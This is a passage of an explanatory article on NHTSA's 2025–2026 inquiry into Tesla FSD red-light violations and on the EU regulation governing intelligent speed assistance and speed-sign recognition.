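On 3 December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include:

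- how the software classified each signal, sign and lane marking, and whether it was right;
- whether this conflicted with the map;
- what the car planned to do;
- what it displayed to the driver, and when.

These records could show whether the software missed a red light or detected it and then ignored it. If they identify the signal the software was following, they could also show whether it followed the wrong one.

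NHTSA also asked how many miles the cars had driven with FSD engaged. Without that figure, nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate from the reports. About 25 reports would mean one reported violation per 40,000 red lights if FSD had encountered a million of them, or one per 40 million if it had encountered a billion. Mileage is only a substitute for the number of red lights, though, and many violations probably go unreported.

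Human supervision makes the record harder to interpret. If a driver brakes in time at a red light, the software's mistake may never appear in a complaint or crash report. The inquiry therefore focuses on whether drivers have enough warning and time to intervene when FSD acts suddenly. It does not test the software against a maximum violation rate.

Tesla took longer to answer NHTSA's questions than the agency first allowed. In January 2026, Tesla still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to an NHTSA memo (2026). In March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave the company until 13 April to describe its own tests and its software changes. Electrek reported that month that the inquiry was still running and that NHTSA had just moved a separate one, about FSD in poor visibility, to a more advanced stage. The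 red-light inquiry does not appear to have reached that stage or led to a recall by early December 2026.

### What European law requires for speed limits

The European Union tests a car's recognition of speed-limit signs before the car goes on sale. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets requirements for intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the speed limit and either warns about speeding or slows the car. The system must recognise every sign that displays a numerical limit for that type of vehicle, and determine the limit within two seconds of the car passing the sign. In two seconds, a car travels 28 metres at 50 km/h and 72 metres at 130 km/h.

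This requirement applies at least to signs with a standard design, size and position and no significant damage. Fading, bending or vandalism can exempt a sign if it significantly changes how the sign looks. A system could therefore meet the requirement and still misread many worn signs that drivers have to obey.

The regulation requires the system to indicate some kinds of uncertainty. In certain situations where it has no speed limit available, it must notify the driver. If it displays an assumed limit, it must put a question mark next to the number. A lasting obstruction of the sensor must trigger a failure warning, but temporary sun glare need not.

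The regulation also distinguishes the "applicable" speed limit, which is the legal one, from the "perceived" limit, which the system determines. Manufacturers must report how much of the time or distance drivers keep to the perceived limit. If the system misses a 30 km/h sign and continues to display 50, a driver travelling at 50 counts as keeping to the limit. The figures can therefore help show whether drivers follow the system, but not how often the system is right.

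Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. A manufacturer may also have it switch off automatically when an automated driving system controls the speed, so the two-second requirement need not apply then.
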